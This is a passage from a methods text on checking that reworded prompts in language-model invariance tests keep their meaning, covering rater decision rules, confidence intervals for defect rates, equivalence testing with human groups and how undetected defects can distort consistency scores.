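A disputed pair can stay if the rater objected by mistake or over something irrelevant to the test. If the guidelines already tell raters to ignore the difference, as they might for "co-worker" and "colleague", the researcher can accept the pair and record why. Otherwise, the researcher needs to add a rule, and raters should recheck any earlier pairs it affects so that similar pairs are judged by the same standard.

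Rewriting a variant makes sense when the raters can identify the word causing the problem. For example, a variant that says "snooped in" can be fixed by changing the phrase to "looked at". The result is a new variant, so someone who hasn't seen the old one should rate it from scratch.

Raters sometimes disagree because the source prompt is ambiguous. "A nurse looked at a colleague's medical record without asking" doesn't specify whom the nurse failed to ask. A variant that says "without asking the colleague" will seem equivalent to raters who had assumed this, and different to raters who were thinking of a manager. It is better to write "without asking the colleague" in the source prompt too and check all its variants again, because editing only the variant won't help the next rater who reads the source prompt differently.

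If careful raters still disagree about a pair of prompts after a rewrite, and the disputed difference could affect the answer, the pair should not count as evidence that a model is inconsistent. A model that answers the two versions differently may be responding to a difference in meaning that some of the raters also saw. For a small test with plenty of other prompts, discarding the pair is the simplest solution.

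However, discarding every disputed pair may leave mostly short, factual prompts, with few of the morally difficult cases that the test was supposed to cover. A researcher can instead keep disputed pairs in a separate group and report the model's results with and without them. If a model changes its answer on 4% of the undisputed pairs and 30% of the disputed ones, the 4% is the better estimate of its sensitivity to wording alone. The 30% may still interest someone who wants to know how the model handles wording that people interpret differently.

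## From ratings to a certified set of prompts

Once raters have judged the pairs and any disputes are settled, a researcher can certify the whole set of prompts. A certificate is a claim, backed by the ratings, about which aspects of meaning the variants preserve and how many variants fail. A simple example is "About 97% of these instructions ask for the same task as the originals", which is more useful than "human raters validated the instructions".

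### Rating every pair or a sample

If raters judge every pair, the researcher can remove all the defective pairs they find. Judging only a random sample lets the researcher estimate how many defective pairs the set contains, but not identify the ones outside the sample.

Sampling takes far less time. Kim and colleagues, who reworded orders to simulated household agents, had 6,554 pairs. At 25 seconds per pair, three raters would need about 137 hours in total to judge them all, compared with about seven hours for the 328 pairs they judged.

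Rating every pair is worthwhile for a small set, or for a strict test in which one bad variant can spoil a prompt's result, but it doesn't remove every defect. If 5.4% of pairs are defective and raters catch half of the defective ones, about 2.8% of the pairs that remain after the researcher removes the rejected ones are still defective.

A researcher can also combine the two approaches by having raters judge every pair of a risky kind, such as synonym swaps, and a sample of the rest. In either case, the researcher should draw the sample at random from the final set, after any automatic screening.

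### The agent-instruction study

Kim and colleagues started with 226 orders such as "put a book in sidetable" and reworded each in 29 ways. Two of these changed only the names of the objects, as in "put a novel in the end table". Nine changed only the rest of the sentence, for example by turning the order into a hint such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". The other 18 changed both.

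They sampled 328 pairs of prompts, about 11 of each kind. Three volunteers from their research group independently judged whether both versions asked the agent to do the same thing. The object, the destination, the number of objects and any cleaning, heating or cooling had to match. Raters were to reject a version too vague to interpret. The raters had a list of everything in the simulated household, so they could check whether an object's new name might also fit a different object.

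The instructions gave no hint of which answer would favor the researchers, and the raters finished before anyone tested an agent.

All three raters accepted 289 of the 328 pairs (88.1%), and at least two accepted 324 (98.8%). The researchers then reviewed the 39 pairs on which the raters had split. They judged 30 equivalent and eight ambiguous, and counted one doubtful case, "tine" for "fork", as a failure. That left 319 good pairs, or 97.3%.

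The failures all came from word substitutions, such as "saucepan" for "pot" or "love apple" for "tomato". The household also contains a pan and an apple, so an agent could reasonably fetch the wrong thing.

### Unanimity, majority or average

The same votes give quite different results under different rules:

| Rule | Pairs accepted | Known defects accepted | Good pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
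| Majority | 324 | 5 to 9 | 0 to 4 |
| Unanimity | 289 | 0 | 30 |
| Unanimity, with researchers deciding split votes | 319 | 0 | 0 |

The table treats the researchers' decisions as correct, so the last row is perfect by definition. The first row has ranges because the paper doesn't break down the nine failures by vote. A majority of raters rejected only four pairs, so a majority must have accepted at least five of the nine.

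Majority voting favors accepting prompts, and accepting a defective prompt is a more dangerous error in an invariance test than rejecting a sound one. Adding raters helps only if each rater is more likely than not to notice a defect. If each has a 40% chance, going from 3 raters to 15 lowers the share of defects that a majority catches from 35% to 21%.

Requiring every rater to approve a pair makes rejection more likely with each added rater. If each rater independently objects to 5% of good pairs, a panel of ten will wrongly reject about 40% of them.

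When raters use a scale, a researcher can accept every pair with an average rating above some threshold. A pair can then pass because some raters scored it highly, even if another rater had doubts about it, and a good pair can fail because its raters were strict.

Having someone review the split votes avoids most of these errors, but gives that person a lot of power. Kim and colleagues overruled the majority both to accept pairs and to reject them. In a second set of reworded tasks, from a simulated science laboratory, the majority rejected three of 145 sampled pairs, and the researchers restored at least two of them. They counted one failure, which had shortened "jam sandwich" to "sandwich". The review would have been more convincing if it had been done by an outsider who didn't know what result the researchers hoped for.

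### How far the sample can be trusted

In the household sample, nine of the 328 pairs (2.7%) were defective. Another sample of 328 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the certificate should give a range.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate *p̂* in a sample of *n* pairs. "Reasonably compatible" means that the two differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors:

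(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96

Solving this for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 319 good pairs out of 328, this is

(0.9726 + 0.0059 ± 0.0186) / 1.0117

or about 94.9% to 98.5%. Between 1.5% and 5.1% of the full set is therefore probably defective. In a set of 6,554 pairs, that means roughly 95 to 336 defective ones, with a best estimate of 180.

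The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), would put the defect rate between 1.0% and 4.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula tends to understate uncertainty in small samples. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing methods on simulated and real yes/no data.

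### What the overall rate hides

The sample supports a claim about the whole set but gives little information about any one kind of rewording. Suppose raters found no defects among the 11 pairs of one kind. If the true defect rate were *d*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *d*)¹¹, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 24%, so the rate could be nearly that high. Each kind has 226 pairs, so as many as 54 could be defective.

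To show that a kind of rewording has a defect rate below 5%, a researcher would need at least 59 pairs in a row without a defect. For all 29 kinds, that is 1,711 pairs.

Combining similar kinds is more informative. Ten of the 29 kinds replace the object's name, and they should account for about 113 of the sampled pairs. If all nine failures belong to this group, as the researchers' description suggests, its defect rate is about 8%, with an interval of 4% to 14%. These rewordings also gave the agents the most trouble. One agent completed 89% of tasks when the object names stayed the same and 12% when they were replaced. An 8% defect rate can't explain such a large drop, but for readers interested in synonyms it is the relevant rate, rather than the overall 2.7%.

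Defects may also come in groups. Kim and colleagues generated the object names and the rest of each sentence separately, then combined them, so one bad name can appear in many instructions. The interval for this set is still sound because the researchers sampled pairs individually. It would have been too narrow if they had sampled a few orders and judged all 29 versions of each, since the versions share words. The interval is also less informative about a new set made with new names.

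However, an advantage of making instructions this way is that a person could probably check every replacement name in a day or so, because an order can name only 65 kinds of item, furniture and lamp in the household. That would remove more defects than checking 328 complete sentences.

### When raters find no defects

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* tests whether models would help a person or animal in little danger before saving an object from damage. In one scene, rain is falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor. Two models screened the reworded scenes on four points:

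- whether the meaning was the same
- whether the conditions of the task had survived
- whether the English was natural
- whether the wording had really changed

If either model flagged a problem on any point, the researchers removed the scene rather than repairing it. That left 262 scenes. The researchers read 50 of them and found no change of meaning.

The familiar formula fails completely here, giving a defect rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. It is better to ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample of 50 became surprising:

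(1 − *d*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, because only the highest plausible defect rate matters. In a set of 262 scenes, it means that up to about 15 could be defective. A more exact calculation lowers that to 13 by accounting for the fact that the authors had already read nearly a fifth of the set. Both figures assume that they chose the 50 scenes at random, which the paper doesn't state.

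They also assume that the authors would have recognized every defect. The paper gives the spaniel scene as an example of an acceptable rewording. In the original, whichever the reader handles second "will remain in the rain for another minute", and in the new version it has "to stay exposed to the rain for an extra minute". The facts are the same, but "exposed" arguably makes the wait sound a little worse. Most people would probably accept the change, though a rater asked about severity might mention it.

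If the authors had only a 50% chance of noticing each defective rewording, the upper bound doubles to 11.6%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that checks other models' work. When a checker misses most defects, a result near zero is almost no guide to how many there are.

### Correcting for missed defects

The figures for the household instructions also count a pair as good if all three raters missed its defect, because Kim and colleagues reviewed the 39 split votes but not the 289 unanimous approvals.

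Such misses are probably common. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark errors in translations and later recheck their own work. When rechecking, they marked new errors equal to 30% of their original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. When a colleague did the rechecking, the figures were 59% and 55%. Some of the new marks may have been wrong, but rechecking also brought the translators' judgments closer to those of other translators, so many were probably right. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a similar problem in labeling the contents of research papers, where 26 of 100 labels that had passed a human quality check were wrong.

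Planted items can show how much raters miss. Sensitivity is the share of defective pairs that raters reject, and specificity is the share of good pairs that they accept. If *d* is the true defect rate, then

observed rate = *d* × sensitivity + (1 − *d*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts real defects that raters caught, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *d* gives

*d* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

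Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and the same algebra applies to human raters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation.

If raters catch half of the planted defects and never reject a good pair, their sensitivity is 0.5 and their specificity is 1. For an observed defect rate of 2.7%, the corrected rate is then 0.027/0.5, or 5.4%.

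When defects are rare, the corrected defect rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.98 instead of 1, the corrected rate falls from 5.4% to 1.5%, because false alarms could account for most of the rejections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 0.968 for an automatic judge of whether two reviewers' comments were similar. At that specificity, any observed rate below 3.2% gives a negative corrected rate, which the paper replaces with zero. Reviewing every rejected pair, as Kim and colleagues did, largely avoids the problem by removing false alarms before the calculation.

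Sensitivity is uncertain too. If raters caught 10 of 20 planted defects, their true sensitivity could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. Lee and colleagues calculate an interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the limited sample of real pairs. With 10 of 20 caught and a specificity of exactly 1, the interval for the household set's defect rate would be about 2.4% to 11.9%, compared with 1.5% to 5.1% before correction.

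*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Raters then reject good and defective pairs about equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate, so the researcher needs better instructions or better raters.

Kim and colleagues reported no planted items, but their split votes contain a clue. Of the 39 disputed pairs, 35 had one objection and four had two. In the most favorable case, all four with two objections are among the nine failures, so the raters made 13 objections to those nine pairs. Suppose the raters worked independently and each had the same chance *s* of noticing any defect. Among defects that at least one rater noticed, the average number of objections would then be

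3*s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)³) = 13/9

This gives an *s* of about 35%, and all three raters would miss a defect about 28% of the time. The sample would then contain about 12 failures instead of nine, for a defect rate of 3.8%. The estimate rises if fewer of the four were real failures, or if some defects are harder to spot than others.

### Are planted defects like real ones?

The correction works only if raters find planted defects about as hard to notice as real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a gap between the two in automatic checks on answers that a model produced by searching a database. The checks stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. If human raters showed a similar gap, a researcher who assumed a sensitivity of 0.8 would correct the rate from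 2.7% to 3.4%, when the true figure was about 6.2%. Planting real mistakes from earlier studies, instead of inventing obvious ones, should narrow the gap.

The number of planted defects may also affect the raters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, but they were about as good at telling targets from other objects. The effect was stronger when they learned after each image whether they were right. If half the pairs in a batch are planted defects, raters may therefore be more alert than in ordinary work, and the researcher will overestimate their sensitivity.

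Comparing the meaning of two sentences is not much like searching an image, however. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks without feedback, in which people broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Raters who seldom see a real defect might likewise start to reject harmless differences. It seems safest to keep planted defects fairly rare and not reveal the answers during the task. If 20 were added to the 328 household pairs, planted defects would make up about 6% of the batch.

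Planted defects are better for measuring mistakes than for preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image.

### What a certificate should state

A certificate should contain enough detail for a reader to judge whether it fits another use of the prompts. For the household instructions, it could read as follows:

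| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aspects of meaning | The object, destination, handling and number stay the same. Tone and the form of the request may change. |
| Raters | Three volunteers from the research group who regularly read and write academic English and did not know which answer would favor the benchmark |
| Sample | 328 of 6,554 pairs, spread across 29 kinds of rewording |
| Decision rule | Accept a pair if all three raters approve it, or if the researchers approve it after a split vote |
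| Defect rate | 2.7%, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 5.1% |
| Missed defects | Not measured |
| Rejected pairs | All nine remain in the set |

The entry on meaning limits the claim. "Novel" is narrower than "book", but the change is acceptable here because the agent only has to find the right object. In a library with both novels and textbooks, the same change could be a defect. A test of politeness couldn't rely on this certificate, because the certificate allows an order to be reworded as a hint.

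The decision rule should specify which question on the form determines whether a prompt passes, because the Fragility audit's reviewers often passed a dilemma overall after reporting an unintended change in it. Kappa or AC1 can appear as extra information about the raters, but neither measures the share of prompts that are defective.

Readers also need to know what happened to the rejected pairs. Removing the nine household failures would make little difference to the full set, which probably contains about 170 more failures.

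### The cost of discarding difficult pairs

Kim and colleagues deliberately kept their nine failures. They argue that "love apple" and "cackleberry", an old word for an egg, are real synonyms, and that a robust agent should understand rare words. They make a similar case for the disputed laboratory tasks. They think removing the pairs that people found hardest to judge would make the test easier rather than correct an error.

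A reviewer may judge a pair equivalent even after a rater has objected to it. In one laboratory task, an instruction to find out whether a paper clip conducts electricity was reworded as "It remains a mystery whether the paper clip is electrically conductive". A rater objected that this no longer told the agent to do anything. The researchers accepted the pair because they wanted to test whether agents understand hints like this one.

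The argument is weaker for pairs that remain ambiguous. "Saucepan" is not a rare word, and an agent that fetches the pan instead of the pot may have understood the instruction. If such pairs stay in the set, they belong in a separate group with other disputed pairs.

Discarding prompts can change what a test covers even when each rejection is reasonable. Suppose a set contains 400 factual questions and 100 moral dilemmas, and a unanimity rule rejects 10% of the questions and 60% of the dilemmas. The remaining set has 360 questions and 40 dilemmas, so the share of dilemmas falls from 20% to 10%. Those 40 are probably the clearest ones, on which a model is least likely to change its verdict. A low rate of changed verdicts would then be weak evidence that the model is consistent on harder dilemmas.

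A researcher can check for lost coverage by counting the rejected pairs of each kind. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, screening removed 23 of 285 scenes (8%), but examples of all 34 basic situations remained, so the loss of coverage was probably small. If the losses are concentrated in one kind of prompt, the researcher can write and check replacements, or limit the certificate to the kinds that remain.

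## Testing equivalence by how people answer

Checks based on ratings depend on people noticing and reporting differences between two texts. But people can react to wording without realizing it, as they did when asked for a half-full or half-empty cup. To avoid this problem, a researcher can give the source prompt to one random group and the variant to another, then compare their answers. Each person sees only one text, so nobody has to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

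For example, 200 people could rate how wrong it was for a nurse to have "looked at" a colleague's medical record, while another 200 rate the same question with "snooped in" instead. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Each person can answer many questions, as long as they never see two versions of the same one.

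### Thirty small edits

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Sarah Schröder and colleagues, describes an experiment of this kind in which the edits changed the meaning on purpose. The researchers took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies and changed a few words in each, or in one case a single letter. After an attention check, they had 374 American participants, who rated either the originals or the rewordings from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Here are four of the scenarios:

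| Original | Changed to | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame him" | "shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate "its owner" | "its key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

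The researchers gave the same task to four models, ten times each. One, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. The average shift in the next table is the average size of the change between original and reworded scenarios, ignoring its direction.

| Rater | Average shift | Correlation between own ratings of originals and rewordings | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings |
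|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The edits had little effect on the two GPT models' answers and about half as much effect on Llama's and Centaur's as on people's. The evidence about Llama and Centaur is weaker because their correlations between originals and rewordings did not differ significantly from people's after a correction for multiple comparisons. A further test did find that the edits affected these two models differently from people.

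Two sets of ratings can also correlate highly when they differ a lot, because correlation measures only whether they rise and fall together. GPT-4o-mini rated breaking a wounded combatant's hand for information −3.94 and people rated it −2.30, yet the overall correlation on the originals was 0.99. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings of two older OpenAI models were highly correlated with those of 940 people but clearly different in 52 of 60 situations. Looking at the differences themselves is a better way to find out whether two prompts get the same answers.

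People in the second group saw 30 strange scenarios in a row, including one about an elderly mosquito and another about aliens. The instructions said that strange wording was not a mistake, but seeing so many absurd stories in a row may still have pulled the ratings toward the middle. A better design would give everyone 15 originals and 15 rewordings, taken from different pairs.

All four models are now old, and no one appears to have published a repetition with models from 2026. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) contrasts the result with a slightly more optimistic study, in which careful prompting brought some models' answers close to the spread of human answers in social science tasks. The most similar recent experiment, in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changed one word in causal reasoning problems so that the right answer changed. People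 and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes, so people don't always react correctly to a small edit either, at least when the question requires reasoning.

### Controls that should change the answer

A model scores well on an invariance test by giving the same answer to every rewording, so a model that responded only to the general topic of a prompt would do very well. Edits such as replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully" are useful controls because they should change the answer. GPT-4o-mini's average shift of 0.42 would look like impressive consistency if the rewordings had been real paraphrases. A model that changes its answer on 3% of sound paraphrases and 80% of meaning-changing controls is more trustworthy than one that changes its answer on 1% of the paraphrases and 10% of the controls.

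The controls also test the human part of the study, much as planted items test raters. If people give both prisoner campaigns the same rating, they may not be reading carefully, or the question may not capture the difference.

A researcher should try the controls on people before using them to judge a model, because some edits change people's answers less than expected. In one of the original scenarios, someone drove "an hour out of their way" to pick up a friend whose car had broken down. The reworded version shortened the detour to "a second", but the mean rating only fell from 3.14 to 3.01. People evidently thought that helping a friend was good either way. They would presumably have answered differently if asked how much trouble the driver had gone to.

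Similar answers show at most that any difference in meaning between two texts hardly matters for the question asked. Adding a second question about the facts, such as the size of the favor, would catch more differences.

The spread of the answers can also help detect a change in meaning. When "helped a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection" became "into a busy intersection", the mean fell from 3.32 to 1.76, and the standard deviation rose from 1.01 to 2.67. Some readers probably still imagined a kind act while others imagined a dangerous one. In a different scenario, such opposing reactions could cancel out and leave the mean unchanged.

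### The same label with a different meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) compared people's answers to original and altered texts to check programs that swap words to fool a classifier. They ran nine such programs, including TextFooler, on film and service reviews. Each of 378 participants labeled five altered reviews and five originals as positive or negative, and never saw two versions of the same review. Participants correctly labeled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts.

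This doesn't mean that 28% of the alterations reversed the sentiment, because people also mislabeled 11% of the originals. Suppose a share *f* of the alterations reversed the sentiment and the rest did no harm. Then

0.281 = 0.888*f* + 0.112(1 − *f*)

and *f* is about 22%. If the bad alterations instead made a review so confusing that people could only guess, the share would be about 44%. Confusion was probably part of the problem, since participants gave the altered texts an average of 2.60 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

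In another part of the study, participants saw altered reviews beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 whether the meaning had survived. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of check:

| Program | Correct labels | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

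People labeled Kuleshov's reviews correctly nearly as often as the originals, but the reviews' rating for meaning was only about 2, which stood for "somehow" preserved. A review can lose most of what it says about the plot and still be recognizably positive. Many of these texts would therefore be usable in a test of sentiment, but not in a test where a model has to say what the reviewer disliked.

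### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between two groups does not show that the texts are equivalent, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 and each group has 20 people, the means must differ by about 1.15 points to be significantly different, so a researcher could find a gap of a full point and report no effect. Researchers often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

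In a milder case, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from the originals for four of the nine programs, using a strict 1% threshold. Raters' labels for one of the four, FGA, were correct 84.2% of the time, 4.6 percentage points below the originals. With about 210 labels per program, the 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from roughly 0.3 to 8.9 points, so FGA may well have damaged a noticeable share of the reviews.

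An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore, and the researcher checks whether the data rule this out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method is called two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the true difference is unlikely to be as low as minus the margin, and the other checks whether it is unlikely to be as high as plus the margin. Both must succeed for the researcher to conclude that the versions are equivalent.

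Take a margin of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.8 and 187 people per group, which is half of Schröder and colleagues' sample. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

1.8 × √(2/187) ≈ 0.186

If *D* is the observed difference, the two tests at the 5% level require

(*D* + 0.5)/0.186 ≥ 1.65 and (*D* − 0.5)/0.186 ≤ −1.65

so *D* must lie within 0.5 − 1.65 × 0.186, or about 0.19, of zero. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval has to fit between −0.5 and 0.5. An ordinary significance test needs a difference of about 0.37, which leaves a gap between the two:

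| Observed difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.19 to 0.37 | Undecided |
| Above 0.37 | Significantly different |

With larger groups, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If each group had 1,000 people, an observed difference of 0.25 would be statistically significant but too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

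Lakens gives the example of a study which found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a repetition with 184 people, the average judgments were 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without, on a seven-point scale. Lakens used a margin of 0.384, based on what the original study could reasonably have detected, and both tests succeeded. The repetition therefore ruled out an effect of that size, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

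Two texts can pass an equivalence test without meaning the same thing. Assuming equal groups, the 90% interval for the difference between the hour-long and one-second detours is about −0.10 to 0.36, so this pair would pass with a margin of 0.5 even though their meanings differ.

### Choosing the margin and the sample

The equivalence margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7, so readers can apply a different standard.

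*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest equivalence margin that each result would have passed. This helps show which effects the data rule out, but the paper rightly doesn't call it proof of equivalence, because any result can pass if the researcher may widen the margin after seeing it.

In an invariance test, the margin should also be well below the change in the model's answers that the researcher wants to explain. Suppose a model's average rating changes by 0.4 between a source prompt and its variant. If the test shows only that people's ratings differ by less than 0.5, they could also differ by 0.4.

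Narrower margins require more people. With 187 people per group and a margin of 0.5, two texts that people rate identically on average would pass only about 70% of the time, so about nine of 30 such pairs could be expected to fail. Raising the pass rate to 80% takes about 222 people per group, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Testing 500 pairs at the 0.5 margin with 222 people per group takes 222,000 answers, compared with 1,500 if three raters judge each pair.

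Having the same people answer both versions would need far fewer participants, because it removes the differences between strict and lenient people. But they may recognize the second version and repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Separating the versions by a few weeks would help, though some people would drop out.

### When wording sways people too

The main objection to using people's answers is that framing sways them. People who give harsher ratings when a prompt says "snooped in" could be showing prejudice or making a sensible inference, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

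People's answers can change even when the question's meaning hasn't. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave separate groups different versions of the instructions for rating how offensive a text was. Reversing the order of the answer options changed people's answers significantly. Capitalizing the options or misspelling one of them had no detectable effect. Asking people to be careful changed their answers in a second task, naming emotions, but not in the offensiveness task. The researchers made 18 such comparisons, so about one would have been significant by chance even if no change had any effect.

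The average distance between answers to the original and altered instructions, where 0 means identical, was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for five language models. This doesn't show that people were more easily swayed, because each text got only ten human answers per version but 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. The human figure was also nearly the same for every change, while the models' figures varied widely. Giving the unchanged instructions to a second group would be a simple way to measure how much distance chance alone produces.

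Despite these problems, comparing a model's answers with people's is useful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that turning verbs into nouns in a prompt shifted a model's annotations by 16.5 percentage points, while swapping synonyms shifted them by 3.2. If people given the verb and noun versions also shifted by 15 points, it would be hard to call the model's shift a weakness peculiar to the model. If people shifted by one point, the model's shift would need another explanation.

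How much the objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that a model should ignore loaded language, as a good adviser would, the model isn't excused because people are swayed by it too. The relevant check is whether careful raters find the same facts and request in both versions. But if the claim is that the model reacts to wording in a way that people don't, the researcher has to measure how people react.

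Both checks would be useful for the dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold from another point of view. Two reviewers agreed that the core conflict had survived, yet the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same under surface edits but changed when the point of view changed. Giving the two versions to separate groups of people would show whether they also judge a narrator differently from "the main person".

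### Which check to use

The two checks can disagree, and the disagreement is often informative:

| Raters who compare the texts | Groups who answer separately | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Equivalent answers | Keep the pair |
| Same meaning | Different answers | Look for a missed difference. If there is none, report the pair separately as a possible framing effect. |
| Different meaning | Equivalent answers | Keep the pair only if the difference is irrelevant to the test. Try a more specific question. |
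| Different meaning | Different answers | Reject the pair, or use it as a control |

An undecided result belongs in none of these rows. It calls for more participants or a more cautious claim.

Paired judgments are better for large sets and for factual questions and instructions, where a rater can point to a changed number or missing condition. Separate answers add little there. For example, if someone doesn't know the capital of Australia, their answer to a reworded question won't reveal much about whether its meaning changed.

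Separate answers are most valuable for moral prompts, where tone and implication can affect the verdict without changing any fact. Testing every variant this way is expensive, so it makes sense to test only the wordings that recur in many prompts and the few pairs behind a study's most surprising result. For example, if a model's answers condemn "snooped in" but excuse "looked at", a researcher could test that one pair on 450 people.

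When a study uses both paired judgments and a comparison of people's answers, the paired judgments should come first because they are inexpensive and remove the obvious defects. Different people should do each check, because someone who has compared the texts knows which words changed and can't answer as an ordinary reader would.

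## What undetected meaning changes do to test results

Even after checking, a set of prompts will usually still contain a few pairs whose meanings differ. Arithmetic shows how far these pairs could distort an invariance score, and several recent studies show how such errors have affected real tests.

### How far defects can move the score

Suppose a model changes its answer on 80 of 1,000 pairs, and the ratings suggest that 50 of the pairs are defective. The rate of changed answers on the 950 valid pairs could then be anywhere from 3.2%, if the model changed its answer on all 50 defective pairs (leaving 30 changes on valid pairs), to 8.4%, if all 80 changes were on valid pairs.

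In general, let *F* be the share of all pairs on which the model changes its answer and *d* the share of pairs that are defective. The rate among valid pairs then lies between

max(0, (*F* − *d*)/(1 − *d*)) and min(1, *F*/(1 − *d*))

The maximum and minimum only keep the result between 0 and 1. Since *d* is itself an estimate, a cautious researcher will use the upper end of its confidence interval.

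These bounds assume nothing about how often defective pairs change the model's answer. If they do so with probability *a*, the rate of changed answers among valid pairs is exactly (*F* − *ad*)/(1 − *d*). In the example, *a* = 0.5 gives 5.8%. Controls that deliberately change the meaning can give a rough estimate of *a*, which is probably too high.

The gap between the bounds is about five percentage points whenever *d* is 5% and *F* is at least that large. For an unsteady model this hardly matters, but for a steady one it can be the whole result:

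| Measured rate of changed answers | Rate among valid pairs, if 5% of pairs are defective | Most that defects could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.8% to 42.1% | 12.5% of the changes |
| 20% | 15.8% to 21.1% | 25% |
| 8% | 3.2% to 8.4% | 62.5% |
| 4% | 0% to 4.2% | All of them |

Defective pairs can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose again that 5% of pairs are defective. Model A is more sensitive to changes in meaning, so it changes its answer on 80% of the defective pairs and only 1% of the valid ones. Model B changes its answer on 20% of the defective pairs and 3% of the valid ones. The measured rates are 5.0% for A and 3.9% for B, so B appears more consistent even though it changes its answer three times as often as A on valid pairs.

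### A gap between languages that mostly disappeared

The clearest published example comes from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Developers often use it to compare a model's abilities across languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on it and at first found large gaps between languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. It solved 95.2% in Swahili, even though there is far less Swahili than French text to learn from.

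When they looked at the questions, they found translation errors like these in the German version:

| English | What the German says |
|---|---|
| How many girls are *not* in the girl scouts? | How many girls are in the girl scouts? |
| Artie *rounds* prices to the nearest dollar | Artie rounds prices *up* |
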